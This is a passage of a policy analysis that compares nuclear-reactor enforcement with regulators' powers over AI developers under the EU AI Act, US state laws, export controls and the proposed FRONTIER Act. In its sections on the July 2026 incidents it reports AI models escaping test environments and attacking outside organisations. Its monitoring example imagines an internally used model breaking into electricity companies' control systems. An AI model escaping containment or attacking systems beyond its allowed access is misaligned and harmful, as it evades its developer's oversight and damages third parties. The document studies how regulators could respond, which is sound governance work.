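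Inspectors now give each finding a colour according to its importance for safety: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. Performance indicators, which plants report every quarter, use the same colours. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the current columns:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only green results, or white findings that the company identified itself | Normal inspections |
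| 2. Regulatory response | Other white results | An extra inspection |
| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow result | A broader inspection, and sometimes a request for a safety culture assessment |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded performance | More than one yellow result, or one red | An outside safety culture assessment, written commitments and possibly an order, up to a shutdown |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will operate safely | A shutdown order |

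The first four columns depend far more on how each failing affects safety than on how badly managers behaved. Suppose a plant neglects to test a backup generator for a year. The finding is probably green if the generator would have worked anyway, but it could be yellow if the generator would have failed in an emergency.

The NRC also looks for patterns in management. If a site has at least 20 findings related to human performance in a year, or 12 related to how it finds and fixes problems, the NRC records a "theme". A single finding about staff being afraid to raise concerns can also create a theme if it affects more than one person. A theme that recurs in three consecutive half-yearly assessments becomes a "cross-cutting issue". This leads to a letter and follow-up inspections, but does not by itself move the plant to another column.

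Only the fifth column directly addresses the quality of management. The NRC gives three examples of unacceptable performance:

- several serious violations of the plant's licence, the rules or NRC orders
- a loss of confidence that the company can run the plant in line with its design
- a pattern of management controls failing to stop significant problems from recurring

Millstone resembles the second example and Peach Bottom the third. The NRC expects a plant to pass through column 4 first but does not require it, so the agency could in principle still shut a plant for bad management without a red or yellow finding.

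The NRC seems never to have put a plant in column 5. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Safety Imperfection* counts Davis-Besse and Nebraska's Fort Calhoun as spending three years each in that column, but this is the group's own classification. The NRC had placed both in a separate process for plants already shut down.

When security guards at Peach Bottom were later found asleep, the NRC issued a white finding in February 2008. It neither fined the new owner, Exelon, nor ordered the reactors to reduce power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* treats this as remarkably lenient, but notes that the sleeping in 1987 was a deliberate practice that managers knew about and tolerated. Sleeping guards are also less directly dangerous to a reactor than sleeping operators.

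### Lighter oversight in 2026

In March 2026 the NRC announced that it would reduce inspections by an estimated 38%. It cited the industry's sustained safety performance, an executive order and the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law that directed it to be more efficient. The exemption for white findings that companies identify themselves followed in May. It gives companies more reason to look for their own faults, like the airlines that the FAA spares when they disclose violations. New rules on which problems count as performance deficiencies took effect on 18 May, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

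One of the changes affects the inspection most relevant to management, in which a team checks how well a company finds and resolves its own problems. The Commission kept this inspection, but only once every three years. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes*, the new team has two people instead of four and covers one area instead of four, for an average of 35 hours a year. The remaining area is the company's programme for correcting faults. It apparently doesn't include whether staff feel free to raise concerns, which was the central issue in the second Millstone order.

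Fewer inspections could also hide patterns of poor management. If findings fell by the same 38%, a site that used to receive 20 findings on human performance a year would receive about 12 and no longer reach the threshold for a theme, even though its managers were no better. The NRC replies that it cut areas that took a lot of inspectors' time and produced very few findings or safety benefits. If so, findings should fall by much less than 38%.

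### How a plant gets permission to restart

The procedure for a plant that is shut because of serious performance problems is in the NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023). It follows much the same steps as the three cases:

| Step | Peach Bottom | Millstone | Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written conditions | Order of March 1987 and the restart plan | Two orders in 1996 | Letter of March 2002 and a restart checklist |
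| Outside assessment | An industry body reviewed the restart issues for the company's board | Outsiders checked the design work and the treatment of staff | Consultants evaluated safety culture |
| Staged return | Planned hold points and round-the-clock inspection | Pauses at hold points | Round-the-clock observation up to full power |
| Follow-up | Close monitoring by the NRC | Consultants stayed until 1999 | Annual independent assessments for five years |

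The NRC first sets the conditions for restart, either in an order or in a letter confirming what the company has agreed to do. A panel of NRC officials then reviews the past year of the plant's operation and writes a restart checklist, with a separate document justifying every item. These justifications protect the company against demands unrelated to the shutdown.

Next, the company has to work out why the problems happened, correct them and, as in Romania's procedure for lifting a prohibition, prove that the corrections work. NRC inspectors check the results themselves. The head of the NRC's regional office normally approves the restart with the agreement of senior officials, though a plant under a Commission order may need the Commission's approval.

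The return to full power is gradual. A hold point is a stage that the plant may not pass until the NRC agrees. If the operators make mistakes at low power, the NRC can stop them there, which is safer than finding out at full power whether the new management is any good. (A restart of AI training could use similar stages.)

After the plant leaves this process, the NRC can supervise it more closely than usual for up to two years. This follow-up is particularly important for a management deficiency, because a company that is careful during a shutdown may become less careful once it is earning money again.

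### The cost of a shutdown

The shutdown of Peach Bottom cost Philadelphia Electric $58 million in 1987, by the company's count. That is about $210,000 a day for the nine months from the order to the end of the year, or roughly $150 million over two years if the rate stayed the same. In August 1988 the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, equal to about six days of shutdown costs. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* calls it the largest fine in the agency's history at the time.

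The NRC added a fine despite the cost of the shutdown order. In its evaluation of the restart plan, it said that the order and its cost should have sent a clear message to every reactor owner, and that the fine was meant to increase the deterrent. In the formula from the section on workplace fines, a shutdown makes *F* so large that delaying a correction is almost never profitable.

A shutdown is a weaker deterrent if someone other than the company pays for it. While Peach Bottom was shut down, its customers still needed electricity, and the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission had to decide who was liable for the cost of replacement power. A regulator that wants a shutdown to discourage bad management has to make sure the company cannot add that cost to its customers' bills.

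The NRC was more careful not to reduce safety by losing experienced people. It considered revoking the operators' licences but decided against it, partly because their technical knowledge was valuable and their retraining seemed to have worked. Instead, it proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 current and former operators.

### Judging a safety culture

It is hard to measure whether managers take safety seriously, and a company can reasonably complain if its plant stays shut because of an official's impression. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) found that the NRC had no set criteria for what it or the company had to do before Peach Bottom could restart. GAO thought that the NRC's actions appeared reasonable but that it needed criteria. The present checklists, with their written justifications, partly address this criticism. The NRC also tells its staff to make the conditions for leaving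 column 4 as clear and objective as possible.

However, objective counts can fail to reveal poor management. In GAO's comparison with other plants, Peach Bottom was in the lower range on the NRC's performance ratings, but only five plants had fewer inspection violations. A regulator relying on violation counts would have had little reason to single it out.

At Davis-Besse, a staff survey on culture in November 2003 drew more negative answers from several key departments than one in March had. This could mean that the culture was getting worse, or that staff had become less afraid to criticise it. On 27 February 2004, ten days before approving the restart, the NRC (2004) wrote that the company's efforts had improved the culture overall, but that the agency could not close the checklist item until it understood why the answers had changed.

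The NRC kept checking the company's culture after the restart, so it did not rely only on what it had learned in ten days, which a sceptic might consider too little time. Besides the five years of outside assessments, it sent inspectors back to review the company's response to the survey. They finished in August 2004, five months after the plant was allowed to restart.

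## Sanctions AI developers already face

The European Commission can take an AI model off the EU market, and the law's wording might let it do so for a management deficiency alone. US states can only fine developers. The US federal government has no law written for halting AI models, but in June 2026 it used export controls to stop the release of two. Privacy regulators in Italy and Brazil have also halted AI activity over the handling of personal data. No authority seems to have halted an AI developer's work because its safety management was deficient.

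### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the most advanced models that can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The Commission can also designate other models.

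Article 55 of the Act is the closest counterpart to an SMS mandate. It requires developers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". These duties cover much of what a chemical plant's SMS does, though the article barely addresses who in the company is responsible.

The details are in a voluntary code of practice. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, companies that sign the code agree to write a safety framework. They also agree to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that its own methods are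 adequate.

However, neither the Act nor the guidance defines "adequate". Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects that they don't specify how far a developer must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. The Commission can therefore prove fairly easily that a risk assessment is missing, but would find it much harder to prove that an existing one is too weak. Aviation inspectors have the same difficulty with an SMS that operates but achieves nothing.

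Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing every new model's hacking ability before anyone uses the model. The team is busy and skips the test for the latest model, and the company releases it. The model may be harmless, but nobody knows. This is purely a management deficiency, like an overdue hazard analysis at a chemical plant.

### What the Commission can do about a breach

The Commission publishes the current text of the Act article by article, including *Article 91* on requests for documents, *Article 92* on evaluations of models, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines. Separate procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), cover emergency action.

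| Power | What the Commission needs |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | A need to assess whether the developer complies |
| Evaluate the model | Insufficient information from the developer, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Request measures to comply | A breach of Article 53 or 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright |
| Request measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
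| Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Order emergency measures, such as keeping a model off the market | An apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage |
| Fine the developer | An intentional or negligent breach, or failure to comply with one of the requests above |

For the skipped test, the Commission would probably first ask for the test report. It could also discuss internal testing and safeguards with the company in what the Act calls a structured dialogue, which resembles an inspection of an SMS.

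If the answers were insufficient, the Commission could evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The procedural rules let it demand extensive access, including to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that runs it. It can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the evaluation. The Commission could therefore run the hacking test that the developer skipped, whereas a refinery inspector often has to infer from missing records whether a pipe is sound.

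Article 93 sets uneven conditions for corrective measures. The Commission's power to request compliance does not cover the safety duties in Article 55. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious cause for concern. Restricting or recalling the model is harsher, but Article 93 attaches no such condition to it. Read literally, the article lets the Commission request a withdrawal solely because a developer skipped a safety test, provided the withdrawal is necessary and appropriate.

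A court might well read the article more narrowly. It could hold that withdrawing a popular model is not "necessary" when the company could run the missing test in a week. The officials who enforce the Seveso directive want to find a physical deficiency before they prohibit a plant's operation, even though their law does not clearly require one. The Commission may act similarly.

Emergency measures require a hazard as well as a breach. In this respect they are like OSHA's imminent danger procedure, except that the Commission does not have to persuade a judge first. Emergency measures are orders, whereas Article 93 measures are requests backed by the threat of a fine. A developer might argue in court that the procedural rules cannot create a power to give orders when the Act mentions only requests.

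The Commission can also accept a developer's offer to reduce a risk, make the promise binding and close the matter. The NRC did something similar at Davis-Besse, where it confirmed in a letter what the owner had agreed to do.

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

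### Whether the Act covers a model in training

The Commission's strongest powers are to restrict or recall a model. These stop its supply in the EU, but the developer can keep training it and selling it elsewhere. Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no explicit power to stop a training run. The closest is its power to request risk reduction, which it might stretch to cover a pause in training if an evaluation had found something alarming.

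It is also unclear whether the Act's duties apply before release, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary on models that companies use only in-house. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

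There are also good arguments that the duties begin before release. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use, which would make little sense if the duty began only on release. The Commission also reads the Act this way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, its position is that the duties apply from the start of the pre-training run, the long first phase of training. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

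One way to reconcile the two sides is to read the duties as covering a model's training if the company later releases the model. The Commission could then fine a developer for a careless training run, but only after the model's release, which would be too late to prevent an accident during training.

The case for covering internal use of a finished model is somewhat stronger. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can count as having placed a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt if they are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, but this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. So if a developer gives its engineers an unreleased model as a coding assistant, the Act may cover that use. Whether it does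 depends largely on where the engineers use the model, and most leading developers are in the United States.

### The first EU inquiry

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. About three weeks after that, on 24 August 2026, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

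Just before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment delays the rules for many "high-risk" AI systems to 2027 and 2028. The Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers to evaluate and recall general-purpose models, and it widened the AI Office's responsibilities. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the office now has sole oversight of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. This would include a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model.

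The first known inquiry concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

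By 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because both happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission adopts that argument and wins in court, it will establish that the Act covers how a developer manages its laboratory before it releases anything.

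The likely charge is a management deficiency, since a secure test environment and a sound risk assessment are parts of safety management. But the Commission asked about it after models had hacked real organisations. Its powers also fit the problem poorly. Taking a released model off the market would not make the next test of an unreleased one safer, so a fine or a binding promise to improve the test environment would probably help more.

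The Commission may also struggle to find deficiencies that have not yet caused an incident. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois approved a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The California and New York laws apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold.

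SB 53 requires these companies to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. CSIS summarises the catastrophic risks it must cover as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, as Pistillo points out, so a Californian developer cannot ignore models it has not released. SB 53 is clearer on this point than the AI Act, though its sanctions are much weaker.

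SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but doesn't require those frameworks to be adequate. A framework must address certain subjects, yet the law sets no minimum amount of testing and no limit on the risk a company may accept. The developer that skipped its hacking test broke a promise in its framework, so California's attorney general could sue. If a competitor's framework said only that the company tests for hacking ability "where appropriate", the competitor could skip the same test and probably not break any promise. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague.

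Publishing the frameworks reduces this problem a little, because customers and journalists can compare them. A company that weakens its framework may get bad press. SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about compliance, so a company cannot safely pretend to be stricter than it is.

Illinois goes further by requiring outside assessment. Legislators in California and New York considered the same requirement but removed it before their bills became law. An outside assessor could at least notice that the hacking test is missing, which a state official reading a published framework could not. California relies more on employees and protects those who report dangers to the authorities. New York's law has no such protection, according to CSIS.

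None of these laws lets a regulator halt an AI developer's activities. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and this "kill switch" was one of its most controversial provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. According to Just Security, SB 53 and RAISE make companies disclose information but give regulators no power to stop a deployment.

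The penalties are small. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on severity. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

States have had little time to use these powers, and New York's law is not yet in force. Sun (2026) observed in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* that binding rules on frontier models were arriving faster than their enforcement.

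### What a fine means to a large developer

The formula from the section on workplace fines, in which delay pays if *G > p × F*, shows how much the caps differ. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $30 billion. If it skips finishing its risk assessment, it can release a new model a month earlier and earn an extra $250 million after costs.

| Fine | Amount | Chance of a fine at which skipping stops paying |
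|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | None, even a certain fine is too small |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | None, even a certain fine is too small |
| EU, one tenth of the maximum | $90 million | None, even a certain fine is too small |
| EU, maximum | $900 million | 28% |

The company earns $1 million in about 18 minutes. California could multiply the penalty by alleging many violations, as Washington State did when it cited Nippon Dynawave separately for each week the firm kept using a dangerous tank. But even if California were certain of winning, it would need 250 violations at the maximum penalty to match the gain.

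The EU's maximum fine could deter this developer if the chance of getting caught were above 28%. But the Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so the fine for a first offence that harmed nobody would probably be far below the maximum.

The formula leaves out reputation, which may matter more to an AI company than a $1 million penalty. OSHA's press releases improved compliance at neighbouring workplaces without changing anyone's fine, and a public finding that a developer broke its own safety promises could have a similar effect. The finding could also lead business customers to switch to another company's models.

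A halt costs a developer much more than the US fines. Suppose a new model brings in an extra $250 million a month, a fifth of it from the EU. If the European Commission took the model off the EU market, the developer would lose $50 million a month.

### Export controls and the June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems. It decided not to release the model widely, but Just Security complained at the time that no government could have stopped Anthropic from doing so.

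Two months later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. CSIS describes the directive as blocking access for non-US citizens. In practice it removed the models from public access altogether, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, presumably because a public service cannot easily check every user's citizenship.

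President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June, ten days before the directive, setting up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their frontier models before release. By its terms, the order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so on the government's account a developer needs no permission to release one.

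The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is that OpenAI then limited the 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and said it had done so at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", since the company had planned to release the model openly. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

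It is hard to believe that OpenAI ignored what had just happened to Anthropic. A request carries more pressure when it comes from an agency that has recently shut a competitor's product out of the market. But "licensing" may make the arrangement sound more orderly than it is, because one export-control directive and one delayed launch do not amount to a system. A licence normally comes with published criteria, an application and a right of appeal. The administration finalised its framework in August but did not publish it, so developers cannot know what they have to show.

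The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a president controlling releases in secret and without explicit authority from Congress. It points out that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, which makes it harder to tell a safety measure from retaliation. Published reasons and an appeal, which Seveso operators and airlines both get, would help settle such doubts.

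Neither halt seems to have had much to do with safety management. The think tank traces the government's concern to what the model could do, although unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to Mythos in April, which could suggest a security failing at Anthropic. In the terms used for chemical plants, the government acted on the hazardous substance rather than on how the operator handled it. A developer with excellent safety management could apparently have faced the same directive.

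### Halts under privacy law

Data protection authorities have gone further than safety regulators. Sun lists "bans move faster than fines" as one of the main patterns in his July 2026 survey of enforcement. Italy's treatment of OpenAI fits that pattern well.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that the company had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

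The authority did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, some 21 months after the order, when it imposed a penalty of €15 million. In March 2026 a court annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. The halt had already led the company to make the changes within a month.

In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's use of personal data from its Brazilian users to train AI models, with a penalty of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta failed to comply. It had found that Meta had not explained the practice clearly, made it too hard to object and had not protected children's data properly. Meta could still train models on other data during the suspension. The authority lifted the suspension about two months later, at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and give them a simpler way to opt out.

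Many of these faults were in notices, procedures and controls, so they resemble management deficiencies, and neither authority had to show that a model was dangerous. But privacy law treats using someone's data without a legal basis as a harm in itself. The regulators therefore believed they were stopping an existing harm, whereas a missing safety test only creates the possibility of one. The two orders are good evidence that a regulator can halt an AI company quickly and let it resume once it has fixed its procedures, but weaker evidence that a court would accept a halt over a deficient safety framework.

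## The FRONTIER Act and its emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced by two members of the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the training, release or internal use of an AI model. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", so a management deficiency alone would not be enough. Without such a risk, the bill would do more to expose deficiencies than to correct them, because it would penalise a developer for hiding a weakness from its outside assessor but apparently not for refusing to fix one.

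### The July 2026 incident and two bills

Hugging Face was the first to report the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's escaped models. OpenAI disclosed its part five days later, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute.

Members of Congress introduced two bills within days. One was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes the act's two main parts. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Homeland Security Department could order developers to take emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

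The other was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it turns one part of the pair's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a bill. That draft was about seven weeks old, so the FRONTIER Act was not simply a reaction to the incident.

Neither bill had become law by early December. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one cosponsor wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. But none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September,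 according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. The president could still veto a new version, and Londono (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026) expects the possibility of a veto to favour light rules. The Senate may also prefer its own text. LaCasse (*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*) reports that three senators, including the Republican leader John Thune, were negotiating a separate safety bill in September.

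### Who would have to do what

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and the duties accumulate from one tier to the next.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
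| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Follow a published frontier AI framework, hire an auditor every year, register, and report the risks of internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Retain an independent verification organisation |

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an outside body licensed to assess the largest developers' safety management. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would issue the licences. The Canary Institute's commentary estimates that about five companies would need an IVO.

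The annual auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. The IVO also judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its risk monitoring are good enough. California's SB 53, which the bill would displace along with similar state laws, has no such check.

Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how large and how likely each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the precautions are acceptable. If the chance is 5%, the expected harm is $25 billion and they are not. The test allows more risk when a model is more useful, and it depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well.

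A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or evading its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

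### From a finding to day 30

Suppose a very large developer uses its newest model internally to write and test code. A monitoring program flags anything suspicious the model does, and staff are supposed to review the flags. The IVO discovers 40,000 flags that nobody has read. It concludes that the company's risk monitoring is inadequate but sees no sign of an imminent catastrophe. It recommends that the company hire more reviewers and cut the model off from the internet until they have cleared the backlog. The company agrees to hire the reviewers but refuses to cut the connection, because that would slow its engineers down.

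An IVO has to report at least every six months, and section 5 sets the deadlines that follow each report.

| Day | What happens | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time | Require an extra assessment, on this day or any later one |
| 14 | The company must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do | If it does not reply, seek a fine and a court order to reply |
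| 21 | The IVO gives its opinion that the company's plan is inadequate | Nothing new |
| 30 | The company must send the Under Secretary its own report, including the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment | If it does not, seek a fine and a court order to do so |
| 60 | In this example, the Under Secretary requires an extra assessment, which finds that the backlog has grown | If the company blocks the assessment, seek a fine and a court order to allow it |
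| About 180 | The next regular report repeats the finding | The same steps again |

The government therefore learns of the unread flags on day 0, and the public can learn of them by day 30. But nothing in the table allows an official to order the company to disconnect the model.

The process that could lead to a halt ends on day 0, because this IVO has decided that the model does not pose an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that decides a model does pose such a risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could investigate without a referral, but would also need to find such a risk to order a halt, and an IVO report finding none would make the government's case harder.

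If new information between regular reports convinces the IVO that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must file a supplemental report within seven days and address whether a catastrophe is imminent. The company then has seven days to reply instead of 14, and the government gets its response by day 21.

### Whether a developer may refuse a correction

Refusing a recommended correction does not seem to be a violation in itself, because no clause plainly requires a developer to carry out what the IVO recommends. Section 5 penalises very large developers that fail to retain an IVO, give it access, answer its reports, undergo extra assessments or publish the results. It also penalises a material misrepresentation in the report to the government. The company in the example has to explain its plan by day 14, but a plan to hire reviewers and keep the connection would seem to meet that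 requirement.

The rules on IVO licences also suggest that the drafters expected some developers to refuse corrections. An IVO generally loses its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate precautions. It can keep the licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer failed to carry out. The bill sets no penalty for a developer that ignores such a recommendation.

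A government lawyer could still argue that recommendations must be binding, because section 5 mentions "corrective action obligations" in passing. Section 3 also tells the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might make some corrections compulsory. But that phrase appears in a list about licensing IVOs, so it may refer only to corrections that an IVO has to make to its own work. Even if the Under Secretary did make developers' corrections compulsory, the fines in section 5 might not apply, since they attach to particular subsections.

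US chemical plants have less freedom to refuse, since leaving a hazard analysis team's recommendations unresolved violates OSHA's PSM rule.

The government has a better argument based on the developer's own framework. Section 4 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If the company's framework promises that staff will review every flag within a day, the company breaks the law by leaving the 40,000 flags unread, whatever the IVO recommends.

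A vague promise would be much harder to enforce, but the bill does more than California's law to discourage vagueness. The Under Secretary has to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. A requirement to "describe monitoring procedures" would change little, but a deadline for reviewing flags would give the government something to enforce.

### Fines and court orders

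Violating section 4 or 5 can cost up to $1 million, and each day the violation continues counts as a new one. A large developer that fails to register instead pays $10,000 a day. The $1 million daily maximum is about 60 times OSHA's maximum for an employer that has not corrected a violation on time. The US Attorney General can sue, and so can the attorneys general of states that have opted in to receive the reports.

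A large developer might still find it profitable to break the rules and pay the fines. The company in the previous section's example earned an extra $250 million by releasing a model a month early. One violation that lasted that month would cost at most $30 million. The government would have to prove nine such violations, all at the maximum penalty, before the fines exceeded the gain.

Court orders could matter more. Under either section, the Attorney General can ask for an injunction "ensuring compliance" with it. A judge could order the company to let the IVO into its offices under section 5, but probably not to disconnect the model, because the section doesn't require companies to do that.

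Section 4 might go further, because it covers the company's framework. If the company has promised there not to run a new model internally unless its monitoring works, then 40,000 unread flags plainly break that condition, and the only immediate way to keep the promise is to stop using the model. A court order to comply with the framework would in effect require a halt over a management deficiency, without any finding of imminent catastrophe. But the halt would depend on the company having made that promise, and a cautious lawyer would advise leaving such promises out.

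Section 4 also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement mostly covers the company's ownership and contact details, so it has very little to do with safety. An injunction could in principle stop a developer that never filed, much as European authorities may prohibit a plant from operating when its documents are late, but in practice the company could file the form the same day.

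### What counts as imminent

Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model by a developer in any of the three tiers. The Secretary could therefore stop a training run, which the European Commission has no explicit power to do under the AI Act.

The Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition is looser than the word "imminent" suggests, because a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable chance of a disaster, and that chance can be "present" today even if the disaster is years away. On a literal reading, the Secretary could halt almost any model that carries a material risk of catastrophe.

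A court would probably want more than that. Section 5 directs an IVO to refer a model if its precautions are inadequate "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", which implies that some models with inadequate precautions do not pose such a risk. On the literal reading, hardly any such models would exist. The developer could also point out that "imminent" would have almost no effect on that reading.

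The Hugging Face attack probably would not have justified an emergency order on the stricter reading. The models had evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack, both of which are on the bill's list. But the Secretary would also have needed evidence that such models could soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property in one incident. The duty to report incidents is much easier to trigger. It covers any "loss of control" of a model, a phrase the bill does not define, and requires no minimum harm. In its commentary, the Canary Institute interprets the phrase as including every escape from a test environment.

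### How a halt would proceed

Suppose the new reviewers start on the backlog and discover that the model has broken into the control systems of several electricity companies. The IVO now decides that a catastrophic risk is imminent and refers the case to the Secretary within 72 hours.

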